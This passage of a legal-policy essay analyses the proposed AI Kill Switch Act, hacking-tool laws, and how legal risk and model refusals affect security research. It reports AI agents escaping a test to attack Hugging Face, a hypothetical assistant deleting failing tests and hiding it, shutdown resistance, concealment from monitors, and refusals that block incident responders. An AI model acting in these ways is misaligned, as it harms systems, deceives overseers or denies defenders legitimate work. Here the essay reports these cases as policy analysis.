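The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, 2026, also defines a category of dangerous events, but this definition gives the government power to act. The draft text would require the largest AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop their models, cut off users or shut a model down completely. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, the Secretary could order the company to take any of those steps, in proportion to the incident. Companies would have to report any covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

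One of the four kinds of covered incident occurs when a model does something its developer or operator did not intend and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. That dollar threshold is much lower than the states' $1 billion. The other three kinds of incident require no harm. They are interference with a lawful instruction to shut a model down, a model's concealment of its abilities or actions from a monitoring system, and a "loss-of-control scenario".

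The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a model pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". Courtney Rozen of Reuters paraphrased this as a "risky action" that the developer did not intend, but the general definition does not require risk. The bill gives examples such as disobeying instructions in a "high-stakes context" or gaining unauthorized access to the model's own weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The word "including" introduces these examples, so they do not limit the definition.

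Read literally, the definition covers a lot of ordinary bad behaviour. Suppose a company tells a coding assistant to make a program pass its tests, and the assistant deletes the tests that fail. It has pursued a goal nobody intended, and it may have hidden what it did. Homeland Security would be very unlikely to shut down a model over this, and any shutdown order would have to be proportionate. But the company would have to report it, along with perhaps thousands of similar events, and the department could choose which to treat as emergencies.

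The definition may also fail to cover the case that made the bill famous, in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. It excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill requires red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, to take place in a controlled environment. Homeland Security could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once the models escaped, while OpenAI could answer that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. The draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, as Virtualization & Cloud Review points out, so its drafters were probably not thinking of this case. Congress could solve the problem by ending the exclusion as soon as a model affects a computer outside the test.

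### The power to order a shutdown

The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, and report to Congress afterwards. The Secretary could issue an order only after an incident had occurred. This is stricter than the sponsors' description of the bill. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, refers to a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". But three of the four kinds of incident require no harm, so the limit is weaker than it looks.

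A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to respond, and silence would count as a refusal. A company that filed at the last moment could therefore spend a week under the order before getting an answer. Disobeying the order for that week could bring a penalty of up to $140 million, at $20 million a day. The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to decide. A company whose customers can switch to a rival in an afternoon might gain little from winning months later.

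The bill also repeats the CFAA's problem with website terms. Companies would have to be able to suspend any user whom they or the Secretary identify as posing a risk of "a violation of law or the terms of service". An emergency order could also require a suspension, so after an incident the government could tell a company to cut off a journalist or researcher because they might break the company's own rules. In Lori Drew's case, prosecutors at least had to persuade a jury. Congress could delete the reference to terms of service without weakening the government's ability to stop a runaway model.

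The Secretary would also have to update the definitions of the companies and systems the Act covers within 90 days of its passage and every year after that. The bill lists factors to consider, including the burden on small businesses, but sets no minimum size. The Secretary could not use this power to redefine a covered incident, so Congress would keep control of that trigger, which is loosely defined.

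### For and against a kill switch

In a statement quoted by CFO Dive, Rep. Ted Lieu argues that the technology has moved "from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions". An agent can do damage before anyone reads what it has done, whereas a bad answer has no effect until someone acts on it. In August, Lieu said that Congress needed to pass the bill this year because advanced models were already hacking other companies, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Two groups that campaign for stronger AI safeguards, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI, support the bill.

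These are good reasons to require companies to be able to stop their models, but weaker reasons for the emergency power. OpenAI did not publicly identify the models that attacked Hugging Face as its own until ten days after the break-in. An official who did not know whose models they were would not have known which company to order to stop them. OpenAI's own staff could have acted much sooner with better monitoring.

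*EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026), a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls for new legislation to focus on risks that recent incidents have demonstrated. It argues that stronger sandboxing and monitoring could have prevented the Hugging Face attack or reduced the damage. On that view, Congress should require better containment before it gives an official the power to shut down a model after containment fails. Congress could do both, though, and a shutdown power would still be useful if a company refused to stop a model that was doing serious harm.

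Foreign customers have their own reasons to object. *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" in American technology after the White House restricted some access to advanced models overseas. The bill would make it harder to deny that such a switch exists. A hospital in Germany that relied on an American model could lose it because of an incident in Ohio. The Secretary writing the bill's general rules would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but the bill does not repeat that requirement for emergency orders.

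A narrower trigger would answer many of these objections. Congress could allow an order only when a model is acting against its developer's or operator's instructions and has caused or is about to cause serious harm. It could also make the order expire after a few days unless a judge extends it. Homeland Security could then act quickly against an agent attacking hospitals, but it would have to justify keeping the model offline once the attack had stopped.

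## Laws against making or possessing harmful tools

Most of the CFAA punishes people who get into computers or damage them. A tool offence punishes people who make, supply or possess a program that someone could use to break in, even if no one has used it to do so.

A good reason to step in early is that one toolmaker can equip many attackers. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most crime in England and Wales, describes the case of a teenager named Mudd in its guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*. Mudd wrote a program that flooded websites with traffic until they stopped working, used it himself and sold it to others. It made 1.7 million attacks possible. Stopping him at the start would have prevented far more harm than convicting any one of his customers.

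But defenders need many of the same programs. A scanner that looks for weak points in a network works the same way for an attacker and for the network's owner. A legislature can try to protect the owner by making liability depend on what the tool was designed for, what the person intended or how likely criminal use was, or by making an exception for testing. European laws have used all of these approaches.

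### The Budapest Convention and the CFAA

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime is a treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. Article 6 requires countries to punish anyone who makes, sells, imports or distributes a program "designed or adapted primarily" for committing one of the treaty's hacking offences. The person must act without right and intend someone to use the program for such an offence. The article also covers possession with the same intent. It does not impose liability on people with another purpose, such as the authorised testing or protection of a computer system.

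The word "primarily" was a compromise, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001). The treaty's drafters considered covering only devices designed exclusively for crime, but feared that prosecutors could hardly ever prove exclusive design. They also rejected covering all devices, even those made and sold lawfully. They expected their wording to exclude most dual-use tools, though the report states that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

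Countries may opt out of most of Article 6, but they must still punish the sale or distribution of passwords and access codes. The CFAA's own tool offence, § 1030(a)(6), covers little more than that. It applies to anyone who "knowingly and with intent to defraud" traffics in passwords or similar information that would let someone into a computer without authorization. Trafficking means passing the information to someone else, or obtaining it in order to do so.

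The CFAA's offence of trafficking in passwords "or similar information" plainly covers a criminal who sells stolen hospital logins. A researcher who publishes a password-guessing program does not commit it, because she does not intend to defraud anyone and a program is not obviously "similar information". The offence has probably caused less trouble than the rest of the CFAA because it excludes people like her, and because a stranger rarely has a legitimate use for somebody else's password.

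### Britain's test of intent or likely use

Parliament added section 3A to the Computer Misuse Act through the *Police and Justice Act 2006*, whose explanatory notes cite a growing market in "hacker tools" and the duty under Article 6 of the Budapest Convention. But Parliament left out the treaty's limit to tools designed or adapted primarily for computer crime. Section 3A covers any "article", including any program or data, so even a web browser would count. It is an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, to make or supply an article intending someone to use it for a computer crime, or to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" that way.

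Section 3A of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* originally made it a crime to obtain a tool only if the person meant it to be passed on for criminal use. The version in force from May 2015 also covers a person who intends to use the tool criminally himself. The kind of tool hardly matters under this rule, so someone who downloads an ordinary network scanner to break into his employer's computers has committed an offence before he runs it. If he downloads it for work and decides to misuse it a month later, he has not committed this offence, because section 3A does not make possession alone a crime.

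The offence based on belief is more troubling for researchers, because it requires no criminal purpose. A researcher who publishes code that demonstrates a flaw, hoping that people will fix it, may well believe that some readers will use it to attack. The Act doesn't define "likely". The CPS tells prosecutors that they must prove belief, not just suspicion. It also tells them to consider whether the tool is widely used for legitimate purposes, has many users and is sold through legitimate channels, and whether the suspect gave it to a vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly.

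These factors protect an established commercial product better than a new free one. On the day a student publishes a scanner, it has no users and no record of legitimate use, and she has posted it openly. Another factor is whether the suspect developed the tool "primarily, deliberately and for the sole purpose" of committing an offence. A tool's primary purpose need not be its sole purpose, so this factor combines the Budapest Convention's primary-purpose test with the sole-purpose test that its drafters rejected. The guidance is still better than none, but prosecutors can rewrite it without Parliament's approval.

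The CPS describes few cases that included a charge under section 3A, and one of them is Lewys Martin's. He pleaded guilty to that charge and several other computer offences over attacks on targets including the websites of Oxford and Cambridge universities and Kent Police, and the Court of Appeal upheld his two-year sentence. Martin and Mudd had both attacked real computers, so their cases are poor evidence of what would happen to a researcher who had only published a tool.

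### Germany's test of purpose

Section 202c of the German Criminal Code, in force since August 2007, makes it an offence to prepare certain computer crimes by making, obtaining, selling or distributing programs "whose purpose" is to commit them. German lawmakers left out the word "primarily".

Stuckenberg, a legal scholar, had warned the German parliament that people can commit computer crimes with harmless everyday programs, so a program's suitability for crime should not be enough to ban it. The final text didn't settle the matter, and Schuster (2008) found contradictory statements in the legislative record about what "purpose" meant. If it meant a program's objective purpose, the ban could cover dual-use tools that security professionals use every day. A program has no aims of its own, so a court also had to decide whose aims counted.

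The head of a security company, a university teacher and a Linux user challenged section 202c in Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. In BVerfG's *2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), the court declined to hear their complaints because they were not at real risk of prosecution, and it based this on a narrow reading of the section. Under that reading, the section covers a program only if someone developed or modified it with the intention of using it for one of the listed crimes, so being useful to a criminal is not enough. That intention must also be objectively visible, for instance in the program's form or in advertising clearly aimed at illegal use.

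*Das BVerfG und § 202c StGB*, a set of slides from an event of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, summarises how this applied to the people who had complained. Most of their tools fell outside the ban, and they lacked the necessary intent for the rest. A security company may therefore handle real malware to test a client's defences, even though the malware's author wrote it for crime.

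The three lost their case, but the court's narrow reading of the statute gave them most of the protection they wanted. The statute's wording did not change, so a programmer who read only the statute would not have known about the court's limits. Almost four years later, in January 2013, a draft for a Bundestag inquiry commission (2013) still described uncertainty in security companies and universities. The draft recommended reviewing how the law affected the search for security flaws and, if necessary, clarifying its wording. A court's narrow reading helps a defendant, but it seems to reassure other people less than a clear statute would.

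### Britain's ban on AI tools for child abuse images

The closest AI counterpart to these laws is a new British offence covering tools for making child sexual abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that works to remove such images from the internet, found more AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (IWF, 2026).

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, makes it an offence in England and Wales to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or for "facilitating" their creation. It also bans people from possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing "made or adapted" for that use. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so the offence can cover both a model's weights and a website that runs the model. The maximum sentence is five years. Other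 sections create matching offences in Scotland and Northern Ireland. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes debates, ministers amended the drafting late, in March, to keep it clear and consistent across the United Kingdom.

Section 72 is much stricter about possession than section 3A, because prosecutors do not have to show that the owner of a tool meant to use it. The owner has to prove a defence, for example that he did not know what the tool was and had no reason to suspect it, or that someone sent it to him unasked and he did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Police investigators, intelligence agencies and the communications regulator, Ofcom, have their own defences. Website operators who unknowingly host a tool are protected if they remove it promptly once they find out.

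This strictness is easier to defend than it would be for hacking tools, because a company can hire someone to attack its network, but nobody can validly consent to the creation of child abuse images. The offence was not yet in force in late August 2026, when the government's legislation website still marked section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* as "prospective". Ministers have to make regulations to bring it into force.

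Section 99 of the same Act, in force since 29 June 2026, deals differently with "nudification" tools, which make fake intimate images of real people. It covers making and supplying such a tool but not possessing one. The test is whether a "reasonable person" would think the defendant made or supplied the tool for that use. A developer has a defence if it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from making images without consent. The Home Office published guidance for the police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), in October.

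The reasonable-person test makes it harder for a seller to avoid liability with a disclaimer while advertising the tool to people who want to make fake nude images of their classmates. It also gives an honest developer less warning of what is illegal, because it is hard to predict what a jury will think reasonable.

### Permission to test

A developer can't easily find out whether its model will produce child abuse images without trying to produce one, which is a crime. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were legally blocked from such tests or faced significant legal risk, so they could not tell when their safeguards failed.

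Section 111 is meant to solve this by letting the Secretary of State create defences, by regulation, for people whom the government authorises to test technology. They may investigate whether a tool was made to produce illegal material, or test whether it "may be used" to do so. The second purpose matters most for general-purpose models, whose developers usually didn't intend them to have this ability. The regulations can impose conditions and fees, and can make it an offence to break a condition. A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

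Section 111 took effect on 29 June 2026, but it only gives ministers the power to create defences by regulation. It protects nobody until they make the regulations and authorise someone. The Act lists the offences these defences can cover, including the new image-tool offence. Ministers can change the list, but it does not include making or supplying a nudification tool, or the offence in section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act.

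A permit system suits this problem because few organisations need to run these tests and the material is so harmful. It would work badly for hacking tools, because hospital technicians, students and volunteers who maintain free software all test for security flaws, and most would never apply for a permit. The Budapest Convention's exception depends on a person's purpose, so it can protect people who have no permit. A proposed research defence to the Computer Misuse Act would have to account for the same large group.

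### Why general-purpose models strain a design test

A program that steals passwords contains written instructions for doing so, and an expert witness can read them to a jury. The developer of an image model does not write instructions for making child sexual abuse images. The model learns from a huge collection of pictures, and may be able to produce them by combining what it learned about children with what it learned about adult nudity, even if the collection contained none and nobody designed the model to make them.

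A law against tools designed to make abuse images excludes a general image model, even if that model makes more convincing abuse images than a crude tool built for the purpose. A law against any tool able to make them would cover the general model, but also many image models that people use for advertisements and birthday cards. Parliament chose the design test, which seems right for an offence that can send people to prison for possessing a tool.

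The word "adapt" covers some of what this leaves out. Someone who fine-tunes a general model on abuse images has clearly adapted it for making more. The case is harder if a man removes all of a model's refusals because he wants to make legal adult images, but realises that other people will use his version to make illegal ones. The phrase "for use for creating" suggests a purpose, and a person can foresee a use without it being his purpose. But the British offence does not say "primarily", so a prosecutor could argue that abuse images were one of several uses he had in mind.

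A stranger who downloads that version is in a worse position, because whether the tool is illegal depends on the aims of someone he has never met. If it is illegal, he has to prove that he had no reason to suspect that it was.

### Two models that can find security flaws

Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model that can write software and find flaws in it. A university team fine-tunes the model to find flaws more reliably and publishes its version so that volunteers can repair free software. The table shows how each limit applies to the company and the team.

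| Limit | The company's general model | The university's fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Designed or adapted primarily for crime (Budapest Convention) | Not covered | Not covered, since the team adapted it for repairs |
| Made or modified for crime, with visible evidence of that aim (Germany) | Not covered | Not covered, unless its features or advertising suggest a criminal aim |
| Supplied with the intention that someone commit a crime (section 3A) | Not covered | Not covered |
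| Supplied in the belief that criminal use is likely (section 3A) | Unclear | Unclear, and riskier |
| Trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud (CFAA) | Not covered | Not covered |
| "Made or adapted for use" in crime, if Parliament extended the image-tool wording to hacking | Probably not covered | Probably not covered, but open to argument |
| Exception for testing | Unnecessary under most of these limits | Useful if it depends on purpose; a permit system would require an application |

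The general model's legal status is in serious doubt only under the likely-use test. Suppose people download the model a million times, and one copy in 10,000 goes to someone who uses it for hacking. That makes 100 criminal users, so the company can be almost certain that somebody will misuse the model. But the chance that any particular copy will be misused is only 0.01 per cent, which is too low to count as likely.

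The result depends on whether the "article" is the model or each copy. The notes to the *Police and Justice Act 2006* favour the company, because they require prosecutors in a case involving a quantity of articles to prove their case about at least one particular article, not rely on a belief that some proportion would be misused. But the notes were written with separate items in mind, and a court might decide that a company publishing one file for everyone to download has supplied a single article. Almost every popular model would then be illegal to publish in Britain, which Parliament can't have intended.

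The university faces more risk under this test because a larger share of its users may be attackers and the CPS treats open posting as a warning sign. The team could give the model only to vetted professionals, but then many of the volunteers it wanted to help would not get it.

A design test protects the university as long as its model only finds flaws, since finding a flaw in one's own software is not a crime. The protection becomes less certain if the team also trains the model to write working attacks and avoid detection. A hospital that pays for a realistic test of its defences needs both abilities, even though they look like criminal features. As the model gets better at imitating an attacker, its design becomes weaker evidence of what its makers intended.

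Intent separates the cases more reliably. If a criminal takes the university's model and sells it to people who want to rob banks, his messages and advertisements will often prove his intent. He commits an offence under section 3A, but the university does not. A law on AI hacking tools could require both criminal design and criminal intent, as the Convention does, but it would then miss a criminal who sells an unmodified general model to bank robbers. Requiring only intent would cover him without threatening the model's publisher.

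An intent test lets off a publisher who knows that its model is dangerous and doesn't care. A legislature can reach such a publisher by imposing safety duties or civil liability for an agent's known abilities, without making it a crime to possess the model.

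## Evidence that broad laws deter security research

Suppose the university team decides not to publish its flaw-finding model because its lawyer can't rule out a prosecution. No prosecutor has charged anyone, but the volunteers go without a tool that the law may well have allowed. When people give up lawful and useful work for fear of legal trouble, it is called a chilling effect. Security researchers have long said that the CFAA has this effect, and some now expect AI laws to have it too.

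### Why deterred research is hard to count

An abandoned project leaves no court filing and usually no publication. Prosecution counts are a poor measure of deterrence, because a law that frightened everyone into stopping would produce none. Surveys mostly reach people who still do the work, so they can understate deterrence by missing those who left the field. They can also overstate it, because people who have faced a legal threat are probably more likely to answer. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

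People also drop projects for several reasons at once. A researcher may give up on a device because her lawyer was worried, the equipment was expensive and her best student had graduated. Even she may struggle to say which reason mattered, as Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues point out in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*.

Opponents of reform have used the lack of data as an argument. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) restricts breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. When researchers sought an exemption for security testing, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, replied that the researchers had put "very little in the record" to show that the restriction was stopping anyone.

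### Surveys and interviews

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues (2017) tried to answer that objection. They emailed 1,369 people who had posted about security flaws on mailing lists, and 110 took part. The invitation mentioned only "challenges" facing researchers, not the law. The survey listed, in random order, five possible reasons for not studying a target, such as a lack of computing equipment or a product having few users. This design made it harder for people with a legal grievance to select themselves into the sample.

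More than 38 per cent of respondents agreed that legal concerns had kept them from studying a target. Strong agreement was one and a half times as common for legal concerns as for the other reasons for not studying a target. About 49 per cent had feared legal action at some point, and about a quarter of the whole sample had changed or dropped a project because of that fear. About 22 per cent had received a legal threat, and two people had faced a lawsuit. One respondent wrote, "I sat on a vuln [vulnerability] for a decade".

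These are probably the best numbers available, but only 8 per cent of those invited took part. The answers are also a little inconsistent. A quarter of the respondents who said they had never feared legal action agreed that legal concerns had kept them away from a target. Perhaps they had nothing to fear because they avoided risky targets. The survey predates *Van Buren*, so it can't show how much researchers worry now.

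The same team tested how easily a researcher can get permission. Two academics and two independent researchers asked 75 technology companies for consent to test a product. The academics obtained consent from 13 of 33 companies and the independents from 2 of 20, not counting companies that may never have received the request and exchanges that the team broke off. Four companies wanted editorial control over what the researchers published. Two people the team tried to recruit for the experiment withdrew because they feared retribution from companies. Asking for permission is therefore a poor remedy for researchers without a university affiliation.

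A newer survey provides weaker evidence. For *Under Pressure*, Doe and Whittaker (2026) surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists, whom they recruited through their own websites and social media. Some 52 per cent of the researchers had received a legal threat. Of all respondents who had received one, 63 per cent did not retract or change their work. Across the whole sample, 44 per cent said that fear of threats had affected what they did, but the survey also covered threats from criminals, so that figure does not measure the effect of legal threats alone.

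For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in Britain and the United States about 130 projects and incidents, along with eight professionals who support researchers in legal trouble. Some researchers had abandoned projects or withheld findings. Others were "stockpiling" flaws they had found because they were afraid to report them. According to *Above the Parapets*, a post by disclose.io, three of these stockpilers had been offered "life-changing money" for their stockpiles and their silence. A law that scares researchers into keeping flaws secret may therefore leave those flaws available to richer and less scrupulous buyers.

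Everyone in the researcher group had experience of legal risk, so the interviews can't show how common these reactions are, but they do help to identify the cause. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports that participants mentioned contract law far more often than anything else, followed by the CFAA and then the DMCA. Joseph Lorenzo Hall and Stan Adams of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, had earlier interviewed twenty researchers, according to Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*. Their summary, which Schneier quoted in *The DMCA and its Chilling Effects on Research* (2018), by contrast mentions legal concerns "including the DMCA and especially the CFAA". The two groups are too small and too different to show a trend. But if contracts are now the main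 worry, narrowing a criminal statute will leave much of the fear in place.

### Threats on record

The campaign sites attrition.org and disclose.io both compile news stories about legal threats to researchers. These threats are stronger evidence than reported feelings because they are actual events. But the collections can't show how often researchers are threatened, because a researcher who quietly gives in after one letter from a lawyer is unlikely to appear in either.

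Many of the threats also rest on laws other than the CFAA. A group at Princeton withdrew an accepted paper after a threat under the DMCA. The Christian Science Monitor's *Influencers* reported that the security company FireEye obtained a German injunction in 2015 to stop another firm, ERNW, from releasing details of flaws in a FireEye product. In the newspaper's poll of security experts, 74 per cent voiced concern about companies' legal threats against researchers, but this adds little evidence because it is an opinion about other people's behaviour.

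The case of Justin Shafer, a Texas researcher, is a clearer example of criminal enforcement. He found that a flaw in dental software let anyone view sensitive data, and The Christian Science Monitor reported that the FBI arrested him afterwards. One arrest can deter many researchers, particularly those who work alone and can't tell how their own case differs from his.

### *Sandvig v. Barr*

Job websites use algorithms to rank candidates, and a ranking might put women or Black applicants lower. Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, planned to test for this with invented vacancies and job seekers. They would label each posting and profile as not real. The websites' terms banned false information, so under the theory prosecutors had used against Lori Drew, the professors would be committing a crime.

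They sued in June 2016, before running the tests, along with two other academics and a media organisation. The government argued that the professors faced no real threat, did not fear prosecution, and had done such research before. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, decided in March 2020, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the threat had to be credible by an objective standard, whatever the plaintiffs felt. It found the threat credible because the Justice Department had never ruled out such a case. The head of the department's computer crime section had testified that a prosecution was not "impossible", though he did not expect one. Mislove said he worried that he might be exposing his students to prosecution.

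The court then held that breaking a consumer website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA, and dismissed the case because the planned research was legal. According to *Sandvig v. Barr*, an account by the ACLU of D.C., which represented the plaintiffs, the same court had ruled in 2018 that the Act did prohibit their fake accounts. The plaintiffs appealed because the 2020 ruling included no order against prosecutors, and dropped the appeal after *Van Buren*. The group believes *Van Buren* confirmed its victory, which is slightly optimistic given what footnote 8 of that decision left open.

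*Sandvig* is weak evidence that the CFAA stopped research, since the two professors had done similar work and already had funding and ethics approval for more. It is much better evidence that an undefined term makes it hard to find out what is legal. Even with free help from experienced lawyers, the professors needed almost four years to learn that their experiment was legal, and the court changed its mind about that during the case.

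### What is known about AI researchers

An AI company can stop a researcher by closing her account, without going to court. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Yong and colleagues wrote that some researchers feared suspension or legal reprisal for testing models or publishing what they found. VentureBeat's *Experts call for legal safe harbor* quotes the group as saying that suspensions had occurred at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public interest research. A co-author, the artist Reid Southen, had lost his Midjourney account after sharing images from it. The paper shows that suspensions happen, but it doesn't measure how often.

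Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that much of the published AI safety research comes from laboratories with direct connections to the companies, and that researchers without those connections may be unwilling to break the terms of service. If so, the large amount of published research doesn't show that fears about deterrence are exaggerated. Their account fits the 2017 experiment, in which companies mostly ignored independent researchers.

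No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted account bans or withheld findings among AI researchers. In the closest recent work, *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and consulted 49 experts. They found that many AI researchers did not know the reporting channels existed, and that only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. Only one gave guidance on child sexual abuse material, although a person who attaches such an image as proof of a flaw may be committing a crime. These problems probably keep some findings from the companies that could fix the flaws, but researchers' not knowing where to send a report doesn't show that they are afraid to send one.

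### From a developer's duty to a model's refusal

None of the state AI laws makes a researcher liable for using a model to test a system. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, disclose.io argues that the laws could still deter researchers by giving AI developers another reason to refuse their requests. The argument rests partly on *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The table separates what the laws and the draft contain from predictions.

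| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| A cyberattack is one of the catastrophic risks a large developer must address | State laws such as California's SB 53 |
| The developer must publish a safety framework and take steps to reduce those risks | State laws |
| Possible steps include training models to refuse, filtering requests, monitoring accounts and giving verified organisations access first | NIST's draft |
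| Without more context, security research and misuse may be hard to tell apart | NIST's draft |
| The law makes developers filter more strictly than they otherwise would | Inference |
| Researchers give up useful work as a result | Inference |

The draft offers only limited support for the argument, because NIST describes its contents as voluntary best practices and has not issued a final version. A developer could comply with a state law by relying on account monitoring and blocking fewer requests. California's definition also covers a cyberattack only if a model acts without meaningful human oversight, which is a better reason to restrict autonomous agents than to refuse a human tester's question. But a filter that processes a single request may not be able to detect whether a human is supervising the work, so a cautious company might block requests from both.

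There is better evidence that models confuse defenders with attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Models refused legitimate requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload". They were also more likely to refuse when a student explained that she was on the defending team. Connecticut's definition, under which an authorized test is not a cyberattack, would not have helped that student, because the model could not check her claim and a criminal could make the same one.

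Direct government pressure may matter more than any of these laws. In June 2026, the federal government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 model, and the company suspended access for everyone to comply, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way round the model's safeguards. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that the concern was that Fable could be made to write "proofs of concept", short programs that demonstrate a flaw, which defenders use to understand and repair it. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the restriction. Experts warned that companies might now remove abilities that defenders rely on. Their warning is also a prediction, but the suspension shows how quickly legal pressure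 on a developer can affect all its users.

The effect of state laws on filters should be easier to measure than a researcher's fear of prosecution, because refusals leave a record. Someone could send the competition prompts to the leading models before and after January 1, 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws take effect. Companies will probably release new models around the same time, so a rise in refusals would not prove the laws caused it. If refusals did not rise, disclose.io's argument would look weaker.

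### The blocked responders at Hugging Face

When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents, its staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyze a long log of the agents' actions. This required submitting large quantities of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from deeplearning.ai, identifies the commercial models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

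The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company. The safeguards did not prevent the investigation, but a hospital with no spare hardware and no AI engineers might have been unable to continue.

This case proves that filters can obstruct defenders, but it is poor evidence that AI laws cause the obstruction. Connecticut's duties for developers did not begin until October, and the New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. California's law was, so the timing does not rule out some legal influence, but disclose.io says that AI companies refused requests for help with hacking before legislators drafted any of these laws. It fears that the laws will give companies a reason never to relax their filters.

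Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, told SecureWorld in *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading provider offers incident responders a verified way past its safeguards. Anthropic had made Mythos 5, a version of Fable without the strict cyber safeguards, available to a small number of trusted organisations, but that is of little use to a company outside that group that has just discovered a break-in.

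### Reasons to doubt that the harm is large

Companies now invite much of the research they might once have met with threats. In the 2017 permission experiment, 18 of the 53 companies in the final analysis had a public policy for reporting flaws. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accept reports of security flaws in their AI systems, and many companies pay for reports through bug bounty programmes. These programmes make it safer to do the research a company wants, but they are less help to someone who studies a flaw outside their scope. Google's programme, for instance, excludes one of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines.

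Prosecutions of good-faith researchers also seem to be rare, as Mayer found in the filings from 2012. Since 2022, Justice Department policy has been not to charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. In *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025), the Electronic Frontier Foundation welcomes the policy but objects that it is only an agreement to exercise restraint. The policy also doesn't protect researchers from private lawsuits or claims for breach of contract, the risk that participants in the 2026 interviews mentioned most. The low number of prosecutions is reassuring for researchers who carry on, but it doesn't measure how many gave up.

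Another possibility is that finding flaws is no longer the bottleneck. *Above the Parapets* reports that Anthropic had found 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, and that only 97 of those vulnerabilities had been repaired. If maintainers can't keep up with known flaws, losing a few more reports may do less damage than it used to. This argument is weaker for medical devices and private websites, where outsiders can't simply read the code, and it does not apply to tests for discrimination.

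Filters also prevent harm. Anthropic considered an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at finding vulnerabilities for general release, and Fable has similar abilities. Despite its experience, Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 requests involving attack code, 100 of them from criminals. A filter that blocks 90 per cent of the criminals' requests and 5 per cent of everyone else's will stop 90 criminal requests and 495 legitimate ones. About 85 per cent of the blocked requests are legitimate, but the filter may still be worth having if most defenders can get help elsewhere and most criminals cannot. Open-weight models weaken that case, because a criminal can download GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did. The filter then mainly stops criminals, along with defenders, who lack the skill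 or hardware to run such a model.

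## Ways to protect good-faith research in law

A law that protects security researchers has to distinguish them from criminals who use the same tools and often send the same commands. American lawyers usually start from a definition of good-faith research that the head of the U.S. Copyright Office recommended in 2021. The Department of Justice adopted that definition in May 2022 in *9-48.000*, the section of its manual for prosecutors that covers the CFAA.

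### What counts as good faith

Under the definition, a researcher must access a computer "solely" to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw. She must work in a way designed to avoid harming individuals or the public, and must use what she learns "primarily" to make that type of device or service, or its users, safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owner is not acting in good faith.

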